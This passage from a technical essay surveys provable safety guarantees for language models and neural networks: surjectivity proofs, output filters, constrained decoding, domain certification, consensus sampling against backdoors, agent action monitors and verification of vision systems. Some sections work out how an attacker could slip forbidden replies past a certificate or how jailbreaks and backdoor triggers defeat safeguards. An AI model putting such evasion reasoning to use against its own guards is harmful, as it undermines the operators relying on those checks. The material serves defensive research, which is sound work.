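3. Choose any target $y$ and define $F(x) = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\|y\| + M$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $\|y\| + M + 1$ into itself.
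4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. Some $x^*$ therefore satisfies $x^* = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$.
5. Moving the last term to the other side gives $x^* + f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*)) = y$, so the input $x^*$ produces the output $y$.

The same proof works for a sequence of vectors, which also covers attention. GPT-style transformers apply such building blocks one after another, and a composition of surjective functions is surjective, so for any list of output vectors, some list of input vectors of the same length produces it.

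The theorem holds for any weights, whether the model is untrained, has had extensive safety training or was trained to be dangerous, so it does not show whether safety training makes harmful outputs harder to obtain. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, even a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective. They still take the result as further evidence that safety training is not enough and that developers also need to filter outputs. But someone who can set the input vectors directly usually runs the model on their own computer, where they can also leave out the filter or change the weights.

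### A 37-word sentence from GPT-2

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the theorem on GPT-2. They took 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2 was trained, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. For the first word, they started with an input vector of zeros and adjusted it by gradient descent for 200 steps, until the output vector at that position matched the target. They fixed this input vector and moved on to the next word. The method succeeded for all 45 texts and took about 10 seconds per token.

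The longest news sentence had 37 words. A copyright lawyer might treat such an output as evidence that a model had memorised an article, and the experiment is a good reason to check the input. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers chose an input vector for every position in the sentence and so supplied all the information in the output themselves. GPT-2 also did not continue a prompt on its own, as it usually would.

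### From vectors back to prompts

A user who types text cannot choose arbitrary vectors, because the software looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems therefore do not directly apply to attacks that use prompts and token-by-token generation. A user who uploads pictures has finer control, because pixel values can vary almost continuously. But the picture still passes through an encoder, which may not be able to produce the vectors the attacker needs.

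One of their additional results, Theorem B.3, rules out surjectivity for a simplified form of generation. The network receives a list of freely chosen vectors and produces an output vector $b_1$. It then receives $b_1$ itself as the next input and produces a second vector, $b_2$. Each block passes its input through and adds a correction of limited size, so the whole network can move the vector at any position by at most some constant $C$. Because $b_1$ is the input at the position where $b_2$ comes out,

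$$\|b_2 - b_1\| \le C$$

For any input, two successive vectors are at most $C$ apart. An attacker who fully controls the prompt's vectors, but nothing else, therefore cannot freely choose the whole continuation.

This does not rule out any particular text. In ordinary generation, the software converts $b_1$ into a token and feeds back that token's embedding. By the same reasoning, $b_2$ is then within $C$ of the new input vector. If $C$ is large compared with the distances between token embeddings, that region may still contain, for each token in the vocabulary, a vector that leads to it.

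In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) also distinguish control over vectors from control over text. They study activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal states. Prompts can reach only isolated points among all possible states, and the researchers prove that a steered state almost surely matches none of them. In tests on three open-weight models, they found no prompts that reproduced the steered states. They warn that steering a model into complying with harmful requests does not imply that a prompt could do the same. However, their proof concerns exact internal states, and a prompt may still produce the same text as steering does through a different state.

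Counting gives a more direct result about text. If the software always picks the most probable token, each prompt has exactly one reply. GPT-2 can handle 1,024 tokens at a time, including both the prompt and the reply, so a 600-token reply leaves room for a prompt of at most 424 tokens. There are about $10^{827}$ times as many possible replies of that length as prompts, so almost every 600-token text is impossible to produce this way. But nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and the argument does not apply to replies of fewer than 512 tokens.

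For short texts, a suitable prompt usually exists, because a user can ask a capable model to repeat them. The uncertain cases are texts that a model has learned to refuse to write. The existence theorem does not help an attacker find a suitable prompt, and the search could be intractable in the worst case. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that attackers need only some of their attempts to succeed, and that the many known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) suggest that computing power is rarely the obstacle.

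### Which properties are false, undefined or open

The table applies these results to a language model without any added safeguards.

| Property, for every prompt | Status |
|---|---|
| A different prompt gives different next-token probabilities | Almost surely true in exact arithmetic, but can fail in rounded arithmetic |
| Changing one token never changes a confident answer | False for any useful model |
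| Changing the wording but not the meaning never changes the answer | Undefined without a formal account of meaning |
| The reply is never harmful | Undefined without a formal account of harm |
| A given text has no chance of being the reply | False if the software draws from all tokens |
| A given short, harmless text is never the most likely reply | Almost certainly false for a capable model |
| A given text that the model has learned to refuse is never the most likely reply | Open, and probably false for many texts |

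The property that rewording a sentence never changes a model's output would be precise enough to test if it used a fixed list of permitted word swaps. It would probably be false of a good model, because swaps that preserve the meaning of most sentences will change the meaning of some, and the model should respond to those changes.

The question about refused texts has a definite answer for each text because the number of prompts is finite. One successful prompt would prove the property false. Confirming it by testing every prompt would take about $10^{4800}$ runs even for GPT-2, and current verifiers cannot handle networks of that size. Failed attacks are evidence only about the prompts already tried. A developer who needs a limit that holds for every prompt is therefore more likely to succeed by building it into the system than by looking for it in a finished model.

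## Output limits that hold for every prompt

The simplest built-in limit is a program that checks each reply before the user sees it. If a company never wants its chatbot to send a certain text, the program compares every reply with that text and withholds any match. This works for every prompt, including fluent English, a cipher or a backdoor trigger of ten random tokens, because the program checks only the reply. The guarantee requires no analysis of the model, so it would hold even if a malicious supplier had trained the model, or if the model were surjective and could produce any text.

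Checking GPT-2's output with a program covers all of the roughly $10^{4800}$ possible prompts and takes almost no compute. How much safety this can provide depends on which limits a program can enforce.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces a limit while the model generates text. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives the example of a model that may output only valid US phone numbers. After each token, a program called a parser reads the unfinished reply and lists the tokens that could come next in a valid reply. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and samples from the listed ones. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an early version that works with any model whose next-token probabilities are accessible.

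*ChopChop* (2025) calls such a method sound if every reply it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if every reply that satisfies the constraint remains possible. Soundness is the whole-domain guarantee. It requires care because a parser that looks only one token ahead can lead the model to a point from which no valid reply can be completed, a weakness that *The Format Tax* (2026) attributes to the usual method. The software must also discard replies that reach the length limit before they are complete.

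Limiting a model's output to valid phone numbers guarantees the form of the reply, but the number could still be wrong or belong to a fraudster. An output limit guarantees safety only if every permitted reply is acceptable. A hospital could, for instance, limit a model to the titles of 40 leaflets that its doctors have approved. No prompt could then make the model output anything else, but a patient might still get the wrong leaflet, and the hospital would give up most of what a language model can do.

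### Which limits a program can enforce exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden reply and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any string, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a given string is forbidden.

Such an algorithm can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose an exact guard exists. To decide whether a string $w$ is forbidden, we can run the model on one prompt and random seed after another until it produces $w$, which must happen eventually, and then check whether the guard blocks it. This procedure is the required algorithm.

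A list of banned phrases passes this test, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file when run fails it, because no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program. Any guard that stops every reply forbidden by such a ban also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues stress that this result does not measure how often a guard errs in practice. The impossibility disappears if replies have a maximum length, because a finite table could then list every forbidden reply. To fill in that table for a ban on harmful replies, someone would first have to define harm.

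### Domain certification

A developer who can't rule out forbidden replies entirely can try to make them provably improbable. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for chatbots with a narrow purpose. In their example, a health chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud but complies once the user adds a string of odd symbols. The researchers want a limit on the probability of such replies that holds whatever the user adds.

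Let $F$ be the set of forbidden replies. It need not contain everything off-topic. Emde and colleagues would leave out a reply that only repeats "The sky is blue", since nobody gains from producing it, but might include love poems, which cost the operator computing time. Let $M(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the finished system answers prompt $x$ with exactly the reply $y$. An atomic certificate limits this probability for one reply:

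$$\forall x: \quad M(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon_y$$

A domain certificate sets one limit for every forbidden reply:

$$\forall x, \; \forall y \in F: \quad M(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon$$

In both, $x$ ranges over all token sequences, including nonsense.

To obtain these certificates, Emde and colleagues add a second, much smaller language model, the guide. They train it only on text from the intended subject, so it finds medical answers plausible and tax advice implausible. The guide sees the reply but never the prompt, so no prompt can manipulate it. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

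1. The main model $L$ drafts a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$.
2. The software calculates how probable the draft is under the main model, $L(y \mid x)$, and under the guide, $G(y)$.
3. It sends the draft if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where $k$ is a threshold the operator chooses.
4. Otherwise it asks for a new draft. After $T$ failed drafts, it declines to answer.

The threshold grows with $N$ because the main model, which is given the question, usually assigns each token a higher probability than the guide does. Suppose the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 in an on-topic reply and 0.01 in an off-topic one. The ratio of the main model's probability to the guide's is then $2^N$ for the on-topic reply and $10^N$ for the off-topic one, so only a threshold that grows with $N$ can separate the two for both short and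 long replies.

### Why the bound holds for every prompt

Let $\phi$ be the probability that the software rejects a draft for prompt $x$. The system sends $y$ on attempt $t$ only if it rejected the previous $t-1$ drafts, the main model then drafts $y$, and $y$ passes the test. If $y$ fails the test, the system never sends it, and any bound holds. If $y$ passes,

$$M(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi^{\,t-1} L(y \mid x) \;\le\; T \cdot L(y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

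The first inequality holds because $\phi$ is at most 1, and the second is the acceptance rule rearranged. The prompt does not appear in the final expression, so the bound is the same for all prompts.

To get a forbidden reply through, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the reply improbable enough under the main model to pass. Emde and colleagues consider a prompt that tells the model to repeat the sentence "The cow drinks milk." The instruction makes that sentence far more probable under the main model but doesn't change the guide's estimate, so the ratio rises and the software may reject the draft.

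Suppose $k = 5$, $T = 1$ and a reply has 50 tokens. The factor $2^{kN}$ is then $2^{250}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{75}$. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, then $G(y) = 10^{-100}$ and the bound is about $10^{-25}$. At ten requests per second, such a reply would practically never occur. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.05, the bound is about $10^{10}$. This exceeds 1, so the certificate is vacuous and the test permits the reply under any prompt. The bound equals 1 when the guide gives each token a probability of $2^{-5}$, or about 0.03.

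### The copyright bound behind it

Emde and colleagues adapted the method from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, who wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They compare a model $p$ with a safe model that never had access to the work $C$. In the strictest version of their definition, $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt and reply,

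$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

Adding this up over all replies in a set $E$, such as those that closely resemble $C$, gives a bound on the whole set:

$$p(E \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(E \mid x)$$

If the safe model would produce something resembling $C$ with probability $10^{-100}$ and $k$ is 20, the protected model does so with probability at most about $10^{-94}$.

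One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each reply a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Vyas and colleagues describe a case in which each model reproduces a memorised work half the time. The combined model reproduces neither work, because each work was in only one model's training data.

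They also propose a version that keeps generating drafts until one passes. Its bound is therefore divided by the share of drafts that pass, so a prompt that makes nearly every draft fail weakens the guarantee. VALID builds on this version but avoids the problem by stopping after $T$ attempts.

The safe model in the copyright method sees the prompt, so if a user pastes in a novel and asks for a copy, it complies, and the definition allows the protected model to comply too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a word processor isn't blamed for text that a user pastes into it. However, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The definition also offers no guarantee across many prompts. For a health chatbot, a safe model that followed the user's instructions would be a serious weakness, because one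 jailbreak might work on both models.

### Results on medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The medical chatbot used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as its main model. The guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research. The off-topic answers came from non-medical questions in SQuAD, a general-knowledge collection.

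With the threshold set so that the test wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples, 95% of the off-topic samples in all three subjects had an atomic certificate below $10^{-10}$. But a domain certificate depends on the worst sample, so the other 5% matter more. For the medical chatbot, a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$ meant rejecting about 15% of on-topic answers. Allowing five drafts instead of one roughly halved the false rejections over much of the range tested and raised the bound only fivefold.

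The loss of usefulness was measured on PubMedQA, where a question counted as solved only if the main model chose the right option and the correct written answer passed the test. The model scored 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$, and 47.7% with one of $10^{-10}$. The results were much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that differ in style from the guide's training data. The score was 37.1% at $\varepsilon = 1$, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at $10^{-10}$. The guide apparently learned the style of PubMedQA as well as the subject of medicine.

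Most of these figures come from answers in existing datasets, where one threshold rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of on-topic ones. Answers that Llama wrote itself seem to have been harder to separate. Emde and colleagues' ratios for these answers imply that more than half of the off-topic ones passed when the test rejected 1% of on-topic ones, and at least a tenth passed when it rejected 10%. These results are consistent with the theorem, because the exact wording of a long off-topic answer can be improbable even if the model regularly gives off-topic answers.

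### From one forbidden reply to all of them

A domain certificate of $10^{-10}$ limits the probability of each exact off-topic sequence of tokens, so the chatbot can still go off-topic more often than once in ten billion replies. For example, a model that explained tax fraud in every reply, choosing uniformly at random among $10^{20}$ wordings, would give each wording a probability of $10^{-20}$ and so satisfy the certificate.

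Emde and colleagues give the example of an operator who handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden reply per year. They recommend $\varepsilon \approx 10^{-9}$. That limit is low enough for a single forbidden sequence, but if a million forbidden sequences all reached it, one reply in a thousand would be forbidden, or one every 100 seconds.

The operator really needs a limit on the total. Let $F_N$ be the forbidden replies of length $N$. Adding the atomic bounds, as Vyas and colleagues do for copyright, gives

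$$\Pr\big[\text{the reply is in } F_N \mid x\big] \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F_N)$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the probability that the guide, writing freely, produces any reply in $F_N$. This inequality also holds for every prompt. But with $k = 5$, $N = 50$ and $T = 1$, it is vacuous unless $G(F_N)$ is below $2^{-250}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-76}$. A guide that wrote something forbidden once in a trillion replies would miss this by more than 60 orders of magnitude.

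Sampling cannot establish such a small number. If $n$ samples from the guide contain no forbidden replies, the 95% confidence limit on the guide's rate of forbidden replies is about $3/n$, so the operator would need more than $10^{75}$ samples. Emde and colleagues call calculating the sum directly intractable, because $F is so large and nobody can describe it precisely. The sum would be zero if the guide gave every forbidden reply zero probability, as a grammar does in constrained decoding, but a neural guide normally gives every token some probability.

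Emde and colleagues therefore check the domain certificate on a finite set of off-topic samples, so the guarantee covers every prompt but only the replies in that set. For the computer science chatbot, they also replaced the maximum over the samples with the 99.99th percentile, because the guide gave its highest probabilities to meaningless strings such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" repeated many times. Excluding these strings is understandable, since $F$ is supposed to leave out meaningless text, but the percentile would also exclude a dangerous reply with an equally high probability.

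An attacker would look for forbidden replies that no dataset contains. One option is to ask for a long medical introduction first. Suppose the guide gives 0.05 to each of 150 medical tokens and 0.01 to each of 50 forbidden tokens that follow. With $k = 5$ and $T = 1$, the bound for the whole reply is

$$2^{5 \times 200} \cdot 0.05^{150} \cdot 0.01^{50} \approx 10^{6}$$

The 50 forbidden tokens had a bound of $10^{-25}$ on their own, but when they follow the introduction, the certificate is vacuous and the test accepts them. Testing each short passage separately might help, though the published version of VALID tests the reply as a whole.

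### Replies that depend on the question

Hiding the prompt from the guide protects the guide from manipulation but also prevents it from checking whether a reply fits the question. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to file a return. The same answer is bad advice for someone who asks how often to shower, but the guide cannot distinguish the two cases. Training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer would help, since "You should shower once a year" looks less like tax advice.

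A small guide also cannot reliably distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. "Take this with alcohol" and "Do not take this with alcohol" are both plausible medical text. Emde and colleagues accept that VALID probably cannot align a model with people's intentions and can only keep it from producing text on other subjects. A health chatbot's most dangerous replies may well be wrong medical advice, so this leaves much of the risk unaddressed.

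### Whether a general-purpose model could use a guide

The method relies on forbidden text being much less predictable to the guide than permitted text. A guide for a general-purpose assistant would have to treat almost all harmless text as plausible. For Llama 3.3, predicting each token of Reddit stories was about as hard as choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, a probability of about 0.08 per token. That is above the example's threshold of 0.03, so the bound would be vacuous for ordinary prose and for any dangerous text that the guide predicts equally well. Removing dangerous material from the guide's training data would help only a little, because instructions for making a poison consist largely of ordinary English and chemistry.

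A lower $k$ would tighten the bound but also reject more harmless replies. Translations and summaries would be affected most, because they repeat names and numbers from the prompt that the guide cannot predict. A guide that is not given the prompt therefore suits a narrow chatbot much better than a general assistant.

Later methods give the reference model the prompt. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a capable model that may have memorised copyrighted books with a weaker, safe model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, it mixes the two models' probabilities so that the result stays within a set distance of the safe model. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the total never exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the prompt.

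He and colleagues paired the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. At settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, web searches supported 53% of the claims in the combined model's biographies, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Generation was only about 10% slower. They suggest using the same method to enforce safety policies, with a suitable reference model, but their experiments concern copying.

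The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits an average distance, so individual replies can exceed the limit. The smallest allowance tested, 0.1 per token, adds up to 20 over 200 tokens. Under a stricter variant that limits the worst case, with a budget of 20 in natural-logarithm units, a forbidden reply could be $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times as likely as under the safe model. If a jailbreak works on the safe model, the combined model can also follow it without violating the guarantee.

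### Agreement between several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm that combines several models without needing to know which are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws a reply from it, and calculates the reply's probability under every model. It accepts the reply with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them. After $R$ rejections it abstains. A reply that is likely under only one model, such as one caused by a backdoor, is rarely accepted.

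For any prompt $x$ and any set $U$ of unsafe replies, they prove that

$$\Pr\big[\text{the reply is in } U \mid x\big] \le R \cdot \big(\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models on } x\big)$$

where a model's risk is its probability of producing a reply in $U$. Unlike a domain certificate, this limits the total probability of all unsafe replies, and nobody has to define $U$ to run the algorithm. If three of five models each have a risk of one in a million and $R$ is 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the other two models are malicious. To defeat this protection with a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in at least three of the five.

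The right-hand side of the bound still depends on the prompt. A jailbreak that works on all five models makes all their risks high, so the bound permits an unsafe reply. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such universal jailbreaks exist and expect their method to work better against backdoors. The guarantee holds for every prompt, but it is useful only when enough of the models are safe on that prompt.

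The models must also agree closely on wording. Let $Z$ be the sum, over all possible replies, of the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to each reply. The system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. With $R = 10$, that is about 3% if $Z$ is 0.3, but 99% if $Z$ is 0.001. Long replies have so many possible wordings that even two harmless language models may overlap very little. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on synthetic distributions and image generation, and they leave increasing the overlap mostly to future work. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), excludes models that appear unsafe on a particular task and proves a controllable limit on risk.

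### Classifiers as judges, and limits on actions

Another option for general-purpose models is a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. It can take the prompt into account, but its judgement is learned, so it does not provide a limit by construction. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) searched for errors in three such classifiers by drawing boxes around the internal representations of known harmful prompts. The classifiers had scored well in ordinary tests, but in every configuration of boxes tried, the verifier found points that the classifier would let through. Because of the embedding gap, some of these points may not correspond to any text. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a mathematical upper limit on the risk of unsafe output, but it measures that risk with a guardrail model, so any harm that model misses is not counted.

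Exact limits are more practical for actions than for text. When a language model works as an agent, it sends commands to other software, which can check each one before carrying it out. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on certain sequences of actions if and only if an algorithm can recognise the forbidden sequences. For example, a bank could refuse any transfer that would bring an agent's daily total above 500 euros. No prompt, jailbreak or backdoor could make the agent exceed that amount, provided every transfer goes through the monitor and the monitor is secure.

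Such a limit works for any model, however large or general, because it applies to a few well-defined actions rather than the meaning of a text. The agent could still send 499 euros to a fraudster. The bank can reduce that risk by listing approved recipients, but each added rule also blocks some payments that customers want.

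## Guarantees over a described set of meaningful inputs

A payment limit holds whatever an agent reads, but it does not make the agent's decisions correct. A proof of correctness has to exclude static and gibberish, because most networks have no correct answer to give for them. The proof instead covers a described set $S$ of inputs, and its usefulness depends on how closely $S$ matches the inputs the network receives in use. There are too many of those to list. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that a camera could take at least $10^{400}$ different pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Researchers therefore describe the set indirectly, usually with another neural network.

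### A generator in front of the classifier

A generative model $G$ turns a list $z$ of random numbers into an image $G(z)$. If someone connects its output to the classifier's input, the result is a single network that takes $z$ and returns a digit. A verifier can analyse this network like any other, and a proof about every $z$ in a set $Z$ is also a proof about every image that $G$ makes from $Z$:

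$$\forall z \in Z: Q(G(z)) \quad \Leftrightarrow \quad \forall x \in S: Q(x), \qquad S = \{G(z) : z \in Z\}$$

Nobody has to write down which pixel arrays look like digits, because $G$ has learned this from examples.

Fijalkow and Gupta use one generator $G_c$ for each digit $c$ and draw $z$ from a normal distribution. They call a classifier $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-robust if, for every digit,

$$\Pr_{z}\Big[\forall z': \; \|z' - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow \mathrm{class}(G_c(z')) = c\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

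This definition combines a probability with a worst case. A share $\delta$ of the generated images may fail, but an image passes only if the classifier gives the right digit for it and for every image generated from nearby input numbers. The definition can require the right digit because each generator draws only one digit.

The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the numbers in $z$, not to the pixels. A permitted change might make a stroke thicker or more slanted, but it cannot brighten a single pixel unless the generator can produce that image. The flawed classifier whose output depends on the top-left pixel would therefore pass, as long as the generator keeps that pixel black.

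The five people mentioned earlier could identify the digit in only 96 of 100 generated images. Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that a classifier should get at least 89% of this generator's images right, the share that all five found clear, and 96% to match people. A $\delta$ far below 0.04 would require the classifier to identify digits that people cannot.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of generator. Three classifiers trained on ordinary digits scored 99.8% on the test set but only about 93% on images from the generator described earlier, which was also trained on altered digits. They scored about 99% on images from a generator trained only on ordinary digits. Classifiers trained on altered digits scored 95% to 98% on the first generator's images.

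All these figures are accuracies on sampled images, so they don't measure the worst-case part of the definition. Measuring that part would have taken tens of thousands of local robustness checks, and at one minute per check, even 10,000 would take a week for a single classifier. Fijalkow and Gupta searched for failures instead. In under a minute, their attacks found pairs of nearby lists $z$ whose images the network classified differently, even when it had been trained to resist attacks.

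### A second network in the specification

Xie and colleagues keep the pixels as the input and use a second network to decide which images the property applies to. Suppose a car has to brake whenever its camera shows a stop sign. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, but a developer can train a detector $g$ and state the requirement on the driving network $f$ as

$$\forall x \in X: \quad g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{brake}$$

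The described set consists of all images for which $g$ outputs "yes". A verifier analyses both networks together.

In one experiment, a verifier checked whether a classifier gives the right class whenever a detector for that class outputs "yes". For ten kinds of German traffic sign, the verifier proved this for every network tested. The images were only 16 by 16 pixels, the classifiers had 36 hidden neurons and the detectors had 15. For MNIST digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

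A proof of the property is informative only if the detector recognises real signs, because a detector that never outputs "yes" would make the property true of any classifier. A counterexample shows only that the two networks disagree, and the detector may be the one that is wrong.

To cover familiar images in general, Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reproduce it. It usually reproduces images like those in its training data well and others badly. The property becomes

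$$\forall x \in X: \quad \|x - g(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; Q(x)$$

Checking whether an image belongs to this set takes one run of $g$, whereas with a generator it would require a search for a list $z$ that produces the image.

### The dense region of a flow model

An autoencoder does not provide a probability, so a developer cannot use one to ask for, say, the most typical 90% of digits. Abu Zaid and colleagues use a flow model, which is a generator $F$ that can also run backwards. It takes as many random numbers as the image has pixels, and every array of pixels corresponds to exactly one list of numbers. The main building block splits the list into two parts and shifts one part by an amount that depends on the other:

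$$y_1 = z_1, \qquad y_2 = z_2 + m(z_1)$$

Subtracting $m(y_1)$ from $y_2$ reverses the step. The step moves points without stretching or squeezing the space, so it leaves the probability density at each point unchanged. The other permitted steps stretch the space equally everywhere, so the images with the highest probability density always come from the lists of numbers with the highest probability density.

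If the density of $z$ falls steadily as the sum of its absolute values, $\|z\|_1$, increases, the densest region that holds a share $q$ of the probability is

$$S_q = \{F(z) : \|z\|_1 \le r(q)\}$$

where $r(q)$ is the radius that $z$ stays within with probability $q$. Linear inequalities describe the region of $z$ exactly, which suits verifiers.

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on digits of 10 by 10 pixels. Two verifiers proved within seconds that classifiers with up to 15 layers classify every image in a certain region as a 0. But the region was only part of $S_{0.01}$, because one of the tools could not represent the whole set. The proof therefore covers less than 1% of the zeros that the flow model generates.

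Extending the proof to most digits would be much harder than one might expect from these percentages. With 100 pixels and a Laplace distribution, which Abu Zaid and colleagues found to work well, $r$ is about 78 for a region containing 1% of the probability and about 125 for one containing 99%. The larger region has $(125/78)^{100}$, or about $10^{20}$, times the volume. Even small enlargements made Marabou much slower, and it reached its limit of 200 seconds on a region that the other tool, ERAN, proved in 20 milliseconds.

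### Physical settings and a learned camera

The random numbers in these models have no agreed meaning, so a region of them is hard to explain to an engineer. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, replaced them with physical quantities. Their example is a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They took 10,000 images from a driving simulator and trained a decoder $G$ to draw the image for any distance $d$ and angle $\theta$. They then split the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and tried to prove for each cell $B$ that the estimate $P$ is accurate to 25 centimetres:

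$$\forall (d, \theta) \in B: \quad |P(G(d, \theta)) - d| < 0.25$$

The verifier proved this for 55% of the cells, found counterexamples in 14% and could not decide the rest. The work took 208 hours, although the images had only 16 by 16 pixels. When Serrano and colleagues added markings with gaps of varying width, the verifier succeeded on only 37% of the cells, even with a tolerance of 50 centimetres.

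These guarantees are proofs of correctness, because each image is generated from a known distance. A counterexample is also specified by a distance and an angle, so an engineer can park a car at that position and photograph it, which no one could do with a counterexample made of static.

The small number of inputs also makes verification easier. Cutting each of five ranges into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, while cutting each of 784 pixel ranges just in half gives about $10^{236}$. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with five inputs: the distance to the vehicle in front and four numbers for the surroundings. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, though each problem covers only a small range of each input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP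 2026)* (2026) still includes this task.

A car's camera also affects what the car sees next. If the network brakes late, the following image shows a closer obstacle. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, verify this whole loop. With $s_t$ for the physical state at step $t$, $G$ for the learned camera, $C$ for the controller and $h$ for the laws of motion,

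$$s_{t+1} = h\big(s_t, \, C(G(s_t))\big)$$

The verifier starts from a set of states and, for each of the next 20 steps, calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state reachable at that step. If these sets are too imprecise to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the starting set and tries again.

Earlier learned cameras also took random numbers as input to vary the scenery. Geng and colleagues removed this random input, so their decoder draws one image for each state. On ten starting sets per task, this made the calculated sets between 2 and 637 times smaller on average, depending on the task. After 400 seconds, or 800 for the tasks with four variables, the share of starting states for which the method had not determined whether the property holds was 1% for a car climbing a hill, 4% for a pendulum, 8% for a cart balancing a pole and 56% for a braking car.

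Removing the random numbers also removes images from the guarantee, because two photographs of the same state in different light no longer both belong to $S$. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep some variation but tie it to physical causes. Their models reproduced new frames more accurately than generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. On an emergency-braking problem with colour images, which nobody had verified before, the researchers reached a verdict on more than 80% of the states.

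| Approach | The set $S$ contains | How to tell whether a given image is in $S$ | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator (Fijalkow and Gupta) | Images made from random numbers | Search for numbers that produce it | The digit the generator was built to draw |
| Second network (Xie and colleagues) | Images that the network accepts | Run the network | The second network, if it is right |
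| Flow model (Abu Zaid and colleagues) | The model's most typical images | Run the model backwards and compare one number with $r$ | The digit the model was built to draw |
| Learned camera (Serrano and colleagues; Geng and colleagues) | Images drawn for a range of physical states | Search for a state that produces it | The physical state |

### Coverage errors

All four approaches face the objection that the proof is about a model's images, not about the world. Serrano and colleagues accept this and call their result correctness "modulo the learned decoder". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification. The described set $S$ can differ in different ways from the set $M$ of inputs that really occur, and some are more serious than others.

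Real inputs may be missing from $S$. If every training image shows a dry road, the generator may never produce a wet one, and a proof over $S$ can succeed even if the network fails whenever it rains. A larger dataset does not necessarily help. Goldman and Tsotsos explain that dataset builders usually choose some categories and then collect whatever pictures are convenient, for instance from search engines. Statisticians call this quota sampling. Unlike random sampling, it gives no assurance that the pictures are representative in ways the builders did not control.

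Small differences matter as well as missing kinds of weather. A decoder with two inputs can only draw images that lie on a two-dimensional surface in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the slightest sensor noise moves a photograph off it. One repair is to prove local robustness at every image in $S$. If each real image differs from some image in $S$ by at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel, and both show the same thing, the proof extends to the real images:

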